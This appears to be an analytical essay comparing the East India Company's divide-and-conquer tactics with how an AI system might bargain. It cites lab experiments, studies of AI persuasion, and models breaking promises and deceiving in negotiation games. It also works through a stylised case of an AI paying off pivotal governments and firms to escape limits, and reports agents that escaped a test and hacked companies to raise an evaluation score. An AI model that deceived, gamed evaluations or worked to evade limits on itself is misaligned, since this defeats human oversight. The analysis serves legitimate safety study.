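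The Indian states' habit of paying commanders in land and tax rights also looks like one of Hui's expedients. Hui quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that people who are badly off have the strongest motive to innovate but the least capacity to do it. Tipu was in that position after 1792, when he had strong reasons to rebuild Mysore but had lost half its territory.

The distinction between reforms and expedients is less clear than it sounds, though. Hui counts French royal debt as an expedient but Britain's public debt as a reform, because the British debt drew on the general population through a competent administration. The Company also borrowed heavily, and if it had lost the Maratha wars, historians would probably call that borrowing the expedient that ruined it.

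### Land powers and sea powers

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the past five centuries, great powers often formed coalitions against leading powers on the European continent but much less often against the leading naval power. As sea power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller. Alliances with it were also more frequent and larger than alliances against it.

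*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to hegemony, but not leading land powers that were weaker. Nor did they systematically oppose sea powers that were just as dominant at sea.

The 2010 article explains why in a passage reprinted in American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010). States most fear a large army that can cross the border, seize territory and depose the government. Sea powers keep smaller armies and mainly want trade, which they build navies to protect. Other states may resent the terms of trade without fearing for their survival. A continental state that befriends a sea power may get help against a nearer rival, access to markets, or a share of the spoils. Levy and Thompson quote the writer Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that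 the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

By 1915 Britain had ruled most of India for about a century. This does not strictly conflict with Levy and Thompson's claim, because they say that sea powers generally respect the territory of "other leading powers in more developed areas", and their evidence concerns coalitions among great powers. But that qualification narrows the claim considerably. In the same decade, Britain paid for coalitions against Napoleon in Europe and broke up the Maratha confederacy in India. Its navy was equally strong in both cases. A preference for markets therefore cannot by itself explain Britain's restraint in Europe. Something else must have made conquest unattractive there, most likely the strength of the European armies it would have had to beat.

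The argument still fits the Company's early years rather well. Before Plassey, the Company held a few fortified ports, while the inland rulers' cavalry could ruin a province in a season. Hyderabad's motives in 1790 also match the listed reasons for joining a sea power, since the Nizam wanted protection from a neighbour and a third of the conquests.

Sea powers have small armies partly because transporting and supplying soldiers overseas is expensive. The Company then built an army while avoiding most of that cost, by recruiting soldiers in India and paying them from Indian taxes. By 1800 it collected roughly a third of all revenue raised in India, on Roy's estimates, and was a land power in every respect that mattered to its neighbours.

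Levy and Thompson's findings would lead us to expect weak opposition while the Company was a coastal or middling power and strong opposition as it approached dominance. In India the order was nearly the reverse. The broadest coalition formed around 1780, when the Company was still poorer than its three main rivals combined. In 1803, when it was richer than all three together, only two Maratha chiefs fought it. One explanation is that several of the states that should have joined a coalition in 1803 no longer had foreign policies of their own. Habit may also explain part of the pattern, if some courts still treated the Company as a trading body with soldiers, but this explanation is weaker because Nana Fadnavis had dropped that idea by 1780.

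Even after the Company became a land power, it kept a sea power's advantage of a home base that its enemies could not reach. No Indian coalition could occupy London the way a European coalition occupied Paris in 1814. Rulers deciding whether to risk a war therefore had to consider that even a victory might not last.

### What counts as one case

These comparisons make it hard to argue that the Indian states failed because of something peculiar to India. We cannot use them to estimate how likely the next coalition is to fail, partly because the result depends on when the period we study ends. Hui's European period lasts 320 years, from 1495 to 1815. If we ended the Chinese period after its first 300 years, in 356 BC, balancing would seem to have succeeded there too, because every would-be conqueror had been checked. Qin completed its conquest of the other states 135 years later. The Indian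 successor states had little more than a century between Aurangzeb's death and the end of the Peshwa's rule.

The number of separate cases is also small. Two of the book's eight chapters concern Rome, and one of those deals with Greek states whose earlier history another chapter covers. Levy and Thompson have five centuries of coalitions, but the reprinted passage names only the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as leading sea powers. It is hard to separate the effect of sea power from anything else unusual about those three, such as their commercial wealth or their distance from other great powers' armies.

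Later rulers also learned from earlier experience. Some historians quoted by Kaufman and colleagues think the European balance lasted partly because statesmen came to believe in it. If so, Europe's record reflects a learned habit as well as fear. Conquerors learned too, as when Qin took its reforms from Wei and other states, and when Cornwallis delayed his demand for Guntur because an earlier demand had helped to unite the Company's enemies.

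## Laboratory experiments on resisting divide and conquer

Experimenters can avoid some of the problems of historical evidence by giving people the same choice many times, for real money, and changing one condition at a time. In some experiments, a leader takes from one player and shares the proceeds with another. In others, a seller pays buyers to sign contracts that leave the buyers worse off as a group.

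### The coordinated resistance game

The political scientist Barry Weingast developed the coordinated resistance game in the 1990s to study how citizens can stop a ruler from taking their wealth. A leader can leave two other players, A and B, alone, exploit both, or exploit one and reward the other. A and B then decide at the same time whether to object. Exploitation fails only if both object, and objecting lowers a player's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. The table gives the payoffs that the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui used, in the order leader, A, B.

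| Leader's choice | Neither objects | Only A objects | Only B objects | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploits A and rewards B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploits both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the leader exploits A, A loses 6. Half of that is wasted, the leader keeps 2, and B gets 1. B ends up with 9 if it keeps quiet and 7 if it joins a successful protest. A self-interested B therefore keeps quiet, and A, who can see this, has no reason to object alone. If the leader exploits both, each can gain 5 by objecting together, so they only need to trust each other. B resembles the Nizam, who in 1792 took a share of the land that Tipu Sultan gave up, except that B does not have to fight for its share.

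Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, had people play this game for money. When A and B could not communicate, leaders left them both alone only 7 per cent of the time. When A and B could signal whether they meant to object, leaders left them both alone 25 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on whether the signals came before or after the leader's choice. The signals were not binding, so they should have made no difference among purely self-interested players. Some players were evidently willing to give up money to stop the leader.

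In a larger follow-up study, *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) combined 144 of the earlier players with 378 new ones, all students at Purdue University in the United States or Monash University in Australia. The neutrally worded instructions asked players to choose between "X" and "Y" and did not mention exploitation or resistance. Cason and Mui varied how long the same three people stayed together, and whether A and B could send each other a private yes-or-no signal after seeing what the leader did. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when players were still learning. Joint resistance is the share of cases in which both A and B objected after the leader exploited one of them.

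| Grouping | Subjects without and with signals | Joint resistance, no signals | Joint resistance, signals | Leader exploits someone, no signals | Leader exploits someone, signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 72 and 72 | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| Same partners for 8 rounds | 54 and 54 | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Same partners, with a one-in-eight chance of stopping after each round | 54 and 54 | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |
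| Same partners for 50 rounds | 54 and 54 | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |

Leaders soon learned not to exploit both players at once. When they tried it in the first ten rounds, both players objected 69 per cent of the time. After that, more than 95 per cent of exploitation targeted one player and rewarded the other, and joint resistance became rare. This loosely resembles the Company's experience with the coalition of 1780. However, Warren Hastings mostly bought off the coalition's members by returning what the Company had taken from them, while the leader in the game rewards one player with money taken from the other.

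### What the signals did

The beneficiary's signal predicted whether both players would object far better than the victim's did. In the four versions with signals combined, both players objected in 59 per cent of the cases where both had said they would, 19 per cent where only the beneficiary had, 2 per cent where only the victim had, and none where neither had. Victims said they would object about 73 per cent of the time and beneficiaries about 32 per cent.

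These figures overstate the effect of signals, because people who already meant to object were more likely to signal. Comparing groups with and without signals gives better evidence, and leaders exploited people less often with signals under every kind of grouping. The evidence is weakest for the eight-round games, which had only six sessions with signals and six without. Signals also made victims less likely to protest alone. One-sided protests occurred in 28 to 42 per cent of cases without signals and 22 to 29 per cent with them.

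Results differed greatly between sessions. Among players who had signals and kept the same partners for 50 rounds, those in one session resisted jointly 89 per cent of the time, while those in the other five averaged 9 per cent, less than the average without signals. The low figure is partly misleading, because leaders who meet determined resistance stop exploiting people, so the remaining cases of exploitation come mostly from groups that have given up. But the figure also suggests that a group could have the means to coordinate and still settle into submission.

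In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let players write whatever they liked instead of sending only a yes-or-no signal, and joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent. Victims started writing sooner than beneficiaries and argued harder, while beneficiaries more often proposed not resisting. The freedom to write mattered more than having several chances to exchange intentions. Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser, who studied free messages in other coordination games, suggest that such messages help because they also let people convey how strongly they want the other person to follow them. Nana Fadnavis's 1780 letter to Haidar Ali was a free-form message of this kind.

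### Why repetition was not enough

Weingast expected repeated dealings to protect A and B. Suppose the leader will exploit both of them in every later round once either fails to stand by the other. A beneficiary who objects earns 7 instead of 9 now, but 8 instead of 2 in every later round. Objecting is worthwhile for anyone who values the next round more than a quarter as much as the present one. In the games with a random ending, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so self-interest alone could have protected everyone. Leaders still exploited someone in 88 per cent of the rounds without signals.

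Cason and Mui attribute this to the leader's ability to respond to past behaviour too. A leader can turn on a beneficiary who objects and start rewarding the former victim instead. If the former victim then keeps quiet, the player who objected sees their payoff drop from 9 to 2 per round. Among the eight-round games where exploitation persisted, the beneficiary alone objected in the first round in nine games, and the leader switched to exploiting that player in eight of them. When both had objected, the leader switched in 10 of 13 cases. But objecting could also work. In 30 of the eight-round games, leaders tried to divide the players and later stopped, and in 26 of these the beneficiary had objected at some point.

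Cason and Mui tested the fear of retaliation directly with another 54 players. They kept each group together for eight rounds but shuffled the labels A and B every round, so the leader could not tell who had objected before. Beneficiaries then objected 30 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. In games of the same length, private signals had raised joint resistance only to 16 per cent.

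In their 2007 experiment, Cason and Mui also found that players sent different messages when the leader could read them, and that leaders used those messages to choose whom to exploit. Indian rulers could write to each other in secret, at least until the Company's Residents took over their foreign relations, but they could hardly hide an army. Some may therefore have stayed out of coalitions they would have joined in secret.

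### Paying buyers to sign

Experiments on exclusive contracts test the theory of separate offers more directly, because the strong party decides how much to pay. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens had 198 students in Copenhagen play 20 rounds in groups of one seller and two buyers. Each buyer earns 500 if both refuse to sign with the seller. If either signs, a cheaper rival stays out of the market and each buyer earns only 165, plus whatever the seller paid for that buyer's signature. The seller earns 50 if both refuse, and otherwise 500 minus the payments. A signature costs the two buyers 670 in total and gains the seller 450 before payments. That is too little to compensate both buyers, but the seller needs only one signature and can afford the 335 that would compensate one buyer.

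| How the seller makes offers | Predicted exclusion of the rival | Exclusion observed | Predicted cost to the seller | Average cost observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both | Anything from 0 to 100% | 53% | 0 to 450 | 286 |
| Different offers, at the same time | 100% | 59% | 0 to 336 | 254 |
| One after the other, both amounts public | 100% | 81% | 0 or 1 | 248 |
| One after the other, first amount secret | 100% | 74% | 0 or 1 | 261 |

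Letting the seller offer different terms had no significant effect by itself, but letting the seller approach the buyers in turn did. Once the first buyer had signed, the seller offered the second less than 6 on average. The theory was much less accurate about first buyers, predicting that they would sign for almost nothing. They almost never accepted less than 35, and sellers offered them more than 180 on average. Boone and colleagues compare this with ultimatum games, in which people turn down a small share of the money even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

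Some buyers also refused offers that were good for them whatever the other buyer did. When sellers made different offers at the same time, buyers turned down 29 per cent of offers above 335. Sellers who followed the textbook strategy, a large payment to one buyer and almost nothing to the other, earned only 119 on average, compared with 183 for other pairs of offers and 208 for moderate payments to both. Sellers did better by letting each buyer worry that the other would sign than by offering one buyer a large payment. A conqueror may likewise gain more from existing distrust than from a single large bribe.

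The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. An earlier study by Boone and colleagues (2009) found that offering buyers different terms increased exclusion only when sellers approached them one at a time and in secret. Everyone in that study had first played the game with equal offers, and Boone and colleagues suspect that this had made the buyers used to good results. In a 2007 experiment by Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier, by contrast, secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. We cannot tell from these results whether the secret articles in the Company's treaties helped it.

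Landeo and Spier also let buyers talk to each other. The published version, *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier 2009), reports that when sellers had to make both buyers the same offer, talk reduced exclusion and sellers had to offer more. When sellers could treat buyers differently, they responded to talk with more divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was higher than under equal terms. Talking therefore helps most when a rule also requires equal treatment, which agrees with Segal's theoretical result about such rules. The Indian states had many opportunities to talk but could not impose such a rule on the Company.

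An outsider who would benefit from a united front can also help create one. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth player to act as the rival seller. The buyers coordinated better on refusing to sign when this player could communicate with them. France was the nearest equivalent in India, but it had to offer soldiers as well as advice.

### Larger groups

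Most of these games have two potential victims, whereas India had about half a dozen large states. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith (2010) in which sellers had to offer every buyer the same terms. The sellers excluded their rival more often when they needed fewer buyers to sign. This result supports the theory's emphasis on how many parties must hold out.

In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) studied small societies whose members could produce wealth, steal it from one another or protect it together. When members could exchange free messages, most put far less effort into stealing and most groups became much more productive. The game had no leader to divide them, so it resembles the raids of the Marathas and Mysore on their neighbours more than the Company's use of divide and conquer. The results suggest that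 talking can reduce the quarrels that a conqueror would later exploit.

### How far the results apply to rulers

The effect of communication is the most robust finding. It appeared under every kind of grouping that Cason and Mui tried, and Mary Rigdon and Doug Smith replicated it in 2010. In a different game, buyers also benefited from talking when the seller had to treat them alike. But even with signals, leaders exploited someone between 44 and 75 per cent of the time. The advantage of making offers in turn is less certain because it rests on one research team's work, as is the result about hidden identities, which comes from a single set of 54 players.

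Indian courts could already write to each other at length, and their alliances against the Company still broke up. The smaller stakes in the laboratory may explain part of the difference. In the version of the game whose instructions Cason and Mui reprint, 10 units were worth a dollar, so a beneficiary who joined a successful protest gave up 20 cents. The Nizam would have been risking his state. Many people will pay 20 cents to stop a bully, but we can infer little from that about what they would do if they could lose everything.

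The players also knew what everyone would earn and that two objections would certainly stop the leader. Rulers had to guess at such things, and in 1790 Nana and the Nizam could not know whether their armies, even together with Tipu's, would beat the Company. Unlike the bystander in the model by Che and colleagues, everyone in these games could see the common threat, so the experiments cannot show how much of the Indian states' failure to unite came from uncertainty about the Company's aims.

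The experiments also leave out past relations between the players and most of the later consequences of their choices. Players met as strangers, while the Marathas and Hyderabad had fought over revenue for most of the century. The payoffs were the same in every round, so a leader who exploited A did not grow stronger, and B could not use the reward to attack A later. Players therefore had little reason to care about relative gains. The experimenters guaranteed every payment, so players did not have to trust the leader's word, which removes the problem of credible promises that Oak and Swamy consider central.

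Most of these simplifications make resistance easier in the laboratory than it was for Indian rulers, but a few make it harder. For example, players limited to a single yes-or-no signal could not offer each other a share of the gains, whereas rulers could negotiate for months, appoint guarantors and exchange hostages. An experiment closer to the Indian case would let the leader grow stronger with each success and have A and B rob each other for some rounds before the leader arrived.

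## How far an AI system resembles the Company as a bargainer

The leader in those laboratory games was a student with no particular skill at dividing people. An AI system that tried to divide its opponents might be much better at it, and people who cite the Company as a warning usually assume it would be. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on who controls the system.

### Three possible bargainers

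An AI system might pursue aims of its own that nobody gave it or can correct. A firm might control a system and use it to win customers, contracts and favourable laws, or a state might use one to strengthen its army and diplomacy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) similarly sorts imagined disasters in which AI kills nearly everyone by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intended the killing. This distinction is also useful for milder outcomes, because it determines who could hold the bargainer to its word.

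An AI firm resembles the Company most closely, since it has investors, employees and a home government that can change the law. A state backed by AI is more like Britain when it paid for coalitions against Napoleon. An AI system with its own aims has no shareholders or parliament, so Oak and Swamy's argument about the Company's promises applies least well to it. Yet this is the case Carl Shulman described when he imagined AI systems trading technology for factories.

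The entries in this table are judgements, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

| Feature | The Company | An AI system with its own aims | A firm with an AI system | A state with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to every party | Soldiers, trade and sometimes money | Almost any service, while its aims stay hidden | The same services, sold openly | Useful to allies; rivals would fear depending on it |
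| Different offers at once | A few courts at a time | Very many | Very many, within the law | Many, though other states watch its diplomacy |
| Unity of purpose | Three quarrelling governments, and directors in London | Copies may or may not share aims | Managers, staff and investors can disagree | Ministries and parties can disagree |
| Knowledge of each party | Envoys, bankers and interpreters | Whatever its users reveal | Customers' data, within the law | Spies, diplomats and users' data |
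| What backs its promises | Parliament and its reputation | Its reputation, while it needs partners | Courts, regulators and its reputation | Treaties, its reputation and perhaps voters |
| Local helpers | Most of its soldiers and lenders | People who run and supply its hardware | Staff, chip makers and power companies | Mostly its own population |

### Something for everyone

Indian rulers valued the Company mainly for its soldiers, who could fight on only one side of a war. An AI firm can sell the same software to both sides of a dispute, and each side will find it harder to refuse once the other has accepted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. They add that when both sides in a political contest use the best systems, the suppliers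 can still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Competition limits this power. Indian rulers who disliked the Company's terms had only the French to turn to, and the French rarely had enough troops to spare. A government that dislikes one AI firm's terms can buy from another, at least while several firms sell systems of similar quality. But rival firms may all want the same concession from governments, such as lighter regulation, in which case switching suppliers would not help.

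An AI system can also negotiate with many parties at once. Wellesley approached four rulers within a few months in 1798. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while expert debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. This speed would help less in negotiations with a handful of governments than with a large public. In the models of separate offers, the strong party often pays least when it approaches the others one at a time and lets each see what the previous one accepted.

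### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

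The advantage seems to come from how much the systems write. When the researchers limited a system to a debater's speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. When the researchers contacted some people again five to ten months later, the systems' effect on them had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

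Persuasion is much weaker amid the other influences in a person's daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For one group, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's opinion by 21 points.

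Campaigns also have trouble getting voters to talk to a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models out-persuaded standard campaign advertisements. But the participants had agreed to take part. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, American campaigns tried AI texting in 2026 to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand targeted voters.

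Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertising in the midterm elections, and that the polls underestimated the Democrats. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement cannot answer a voter's questions and many other things affect an election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites a more informative estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Simon argues that it is hard to win people's attention and harder to change a view they already hold.

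These experiments mostly measure argument with no offer attached, whereas the Company won Indian rulers over with troops, land and protection and seldom had to convince them that it was right. A system that gave people something valuable would hold their attention more easily than a campaign does, so the results may understate what it could achieve with the public. They may overstate what it could achieve with a government, because a minister knows that the other side wants something. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect by at least 2 points on each of the study's 60 British policy issues.

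### Deals between language models

The board game in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles Indian diplomacy. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can start a private conversation with an opponent and make any deal, but deals are not binding. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games using six language models, including 82 in which one person faced three models.

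Models that could not negotiate won 12.3 per cent of their games, compared with 22.2 per cent under the normal rules. Models told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. In one game, the model playing Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then talked Blue into attacking Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted more help and then turned on Blue to win. O'Neill and colleagues chose this game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such play is.

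The models had no clear advantage over people. The human players won 41.5 per cent of their games, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 per cent from the same starting positions. Models in general were softer negotiators. About 94 per cent of their negotiations ended in a deal, a higher rate than for people, and in each deal they were about six times as likely as people to promise troops to an opponent. Developers have since released stronger models. The game also gives all four players similar starting strength, so it does not test a bargainer that is already much stronger than the rest.

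### Promises with nothing behind them

In the same games, models kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements and people kept 65.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, models won more often when they broke more agreements. When O'Neill and colleagues told models to deceive their opponents where necessary, the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent, and their win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent.

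Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that models broke promises more often in one-off games. They assigned each of nine models a public promise, such as how many fish it would take from a shared lake, told it what the others had promised, and let it choose in private. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of cases, mostly without acknowledging this in their written reasoning. Models may have kept more of their promises in the board game because they made their own deals and faced the same opponents for many turns.

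The Company dealt with the same Indian courts for sixty years, so it had more to lose from a bad reputation than a player in a single board game. An AI system with its own aims would have a similar reason to keep its word while it needed partners, but much less reason afterwards. No law court or parliament could punish it, whereas law courts can enforce a firm's contracts and a state that breaks a treaty may lose allies. But Pitt's India Act did not prevent Wellesley's wars, so a law that restrains a firm today may offer its partners little protection in ten years.

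Promises may also fail to survive a change of leadership. Cornwallis's assurance to the Nizam in 1790 did not help the Nizam under Shore five years later. Developers replace their AI models far more often than London replaced governors-general, and a new model may not honour what an old one promised unless some person or institution forces it to. However, outsiders could test a model's honesty by putting copies of it in staged situations, which no Indian court could do with a governor-general. A capable model might recognise the test, so passing it would be only partly reassuring.

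An AI system could avoid much of this difficulty by delivering its benefits immediately, as Qin sometimes did. A government does not need to trust a promise if the service already works. But the government might then give up its alternatives. If it closed its own agencies because an AI system did their work better, it would depend on that system, as the Nizam depended on the Company after he disbanded his French-officered corps in 1798.

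### Copies and presidencies

The Company's three governments often obstructed one another, as when Calcutta made Bombay abandon its first treaty with Raghunath Rao. Copies of one AI model start with the same dispositions and can exchange messages almost instantly, so they may avoid such quarrels. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

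But copies may not work for the same side. A firm can run one copy of a model for a government and another for that government's opponent, with each instructed to serve its client faithfully. In O'Neill and colleagues' games, the models had rival goals and, judging by their private reasoning, sent deceptive messages in about a fifth of their negotiations. An AI system with its own aims would be more united than the Company only if its copies put those aims ahead of their separate instructions.

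### Knowing each party's price

A bargainer who makes separate offers needs to know roughly the least that each party will accept. The Company learned this from its Residents, bankers and interpreters, and still made mistakes. Experiments suggest that personal details are less useful for persuasion than many people fear. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which AI models became more persuasive when they included more facts, while adapting arguments to a person's attitudes and background added little.

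Those experiments did not test the separate task of finding out what someone would accept. A system that drafted a ministry's negotiating papers and also managed a company's budget could learn how much each could concede. Probably few of the Company's Residents knew an Indian court that well. Using competing suppliers or separate systems for sensitive work would reduce this advantage, but only if the separate systems did not share information.

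### Dependence on helpers

The Company could not have conquered India without Indian soldiers, taxes and loans. An AI system likewise needs people to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its buildings, and they can refuse. Its hardware also stands on some state's territory, whereas no Indian army could reach the Company's headquarters in London. In this respect an AI system is more vulnerable than the Company was, unless it can copy itself to places where nobody will stop it.

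Critch and Tsimerman describe how the dependence might end. In one of their scenarios, an illustration and not a forecast, robotics firms have machines by 2029 that can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more machines. Governments feel threatened, but political parties take opposite sides and most legislatures cannot agree on laws. Many employees become more loyal to the firm that protects them than to their country.

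The Company went through a milder version of this change. Before it took over Bengal's taxes in 1765, it depended heavily on local rulers and bankers, who could have made its position very difficult by refusing to help. By 1803 it still needed Indians, but it no longer needed any one Indian state. An AI system that depended on many interchangeable suppliers would be in a similar position well before robots could replace them all, because if one supplier refused, another could take the business.

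### Conquest as a precedent

The most direct argument for drawing lessons about AI from conquest is Kokotajlo's 2020 essay. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, but by the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon.

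Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can win with few resources, little knowledge of the country and a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. On this view, an AI takeover might look more like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them than a war between people and robots, and the AI advisers would end up in charge.

The essay also gives evidence that a conqueror need not be united. Cortés defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to take over even while competing with one another. That expectation is speculative, and the essay only partly explains why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels as the Spaniards exploited local ones.

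In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

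Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would, on paper, still have been far stronger than the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that loses that many people can no longer organise itself, so the number of survivors matters little. They also disagreed about Africa, where Kokotajlo suggested that tropical disease had kept Europeans out. If it did, the Europeans' slow progress there does not show that their technology and cunning were inadequate.

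Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. The later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* repeats the original claim.

India supports part of each side's case. The Company conquered it largely with local soldiers and without the help of an epidemic like those in the Americas, so outsiders can conquer this way even where disease is not decisive. But the conquest took sixty years, and for most of that time the Company was a large power funded by Bengal's taxes, so India is poor evidence that a very small force can win quickly.

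We also risk choosing only conquests that succeeded. Kokotajlo argues that three huge successes by people from one small region within a few decades cannot be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures to set against them. That is a reasonable answer for the conquistadors, but it does not tell us how often a newcomer with a moderate advantage wins in general, which we would need to know for AI.

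Governments today can also read about these conquests, while the Aztecs and Incas had no such warning. This may help less than one might hope, since in India Nana Fadnavis understood the Company's method by 1780 and still allied with it ten years later.

### One system, three offers

Suppose an AI system offers a government better security, a firm higher profits and the public cheap services, on condition that none of them joins an effort to limit it. If the effort fails, the government will lose £8bn, the firm £4bn, and 10 million adults £2,000 each (£20bn in total). The system can spend £12bn to prevent limits. These figures are invented.

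The public has the most to lose but may be the cheapest group to win over. Suppose that limits on the AI system depend on a boycott of its service, that these limits are worth £2,000 to each person, and that each person who refuses the service raises the boycott's chance of success by one in a million. Refusing then brings that person an expected benefit of 0.2 pence but means giving up a service worth £20. Supplying the service to everyone would cost only £200m.

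The public is much more expensive to win over if it votes, because a vote decides the matter for everybody. For all voters to be better off without limits on the system, it would have to offer each of them more than £2,000, or over £20bn in total. If it could make offers to only some voters, it could win a bare majority for just over £10bn, so a rule requiring it to treat voters equally would help.

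The table shows how the AI system could prevent limits while conceding the least, assuming that each party believes the offer and that the government and the firm expect the others to hold out.

| What limits require | If the public votes | If people decide one by one |
|---|---|---|
| The government, the firm and the public | Just over £4bn, to the firm | £0.2bn in services |
| The government and the public; the law can compel the firm | Just over £8bn, to the government | £0.2bn in services |
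| The government and the firm | Just over £4bn, to the firm | Just over £4bn, to the firm |
| The government alone | Just over £8bn, to the government | Just over £8bn, to the government |

The government is pivotal in every row, because limits fail without it. The firm is pivotal only if limits need its cooperation, perhaps because nobody else can inspect the system or shut it down. A law that can compel the firm therefore doubles the price from £4bn to £8bn, if the public votes or limits do not depend on the public. The public is pivotal as a body in the first two rows, but no single member is. If the firm expects to profit from the system's success, like the collaborators in Park and Tegmark's model, the system does not need to pay the firm.

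The pivotal parties are different if a firm or a state is bargaining instead of the AI system itself. If a firm uses its own AI system to resist limits, the firm makes the offers, and the pivotal parties are its home government and any suppliers it cannot replace. If a state does this, the pivotal parties are mostly other states, especially those that make its chips or host its data centres.

A second country makes limits harder to impose. Suppose the system can move there, and the second government would lose only £3bn if limits failed. Limits then need both governments, so the system can escape them by paying the second just over £3bn, even if the first could otherwise have acted alone. The price may be lower if the second government fears the first more than it fears the system, as the Nizam feared the Marathas more than the Company, because it would then also value the system's offer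 of security. Once it accepted, the first government would have reason to want the same protection, and both could end up depending on the system without being any safer from each other.

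## How states, firms and publics have coordinated over AI, and what would help them

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI firms asked governments to help slow them down. Alliance theory helps explain how rival firms, governments and voters responded, but none of them was bargaining with an AI system. The nearest thing to an AI opponent was the group of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and those agents offered nobody a deal. Events in 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence of whether these parties can act together at all, but only indirect evidence of how they would cope with an AI system that tried to divide them.

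### Firms that would slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report most of the main events:

- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation.
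- **28 July:** Employees of the leading firms publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
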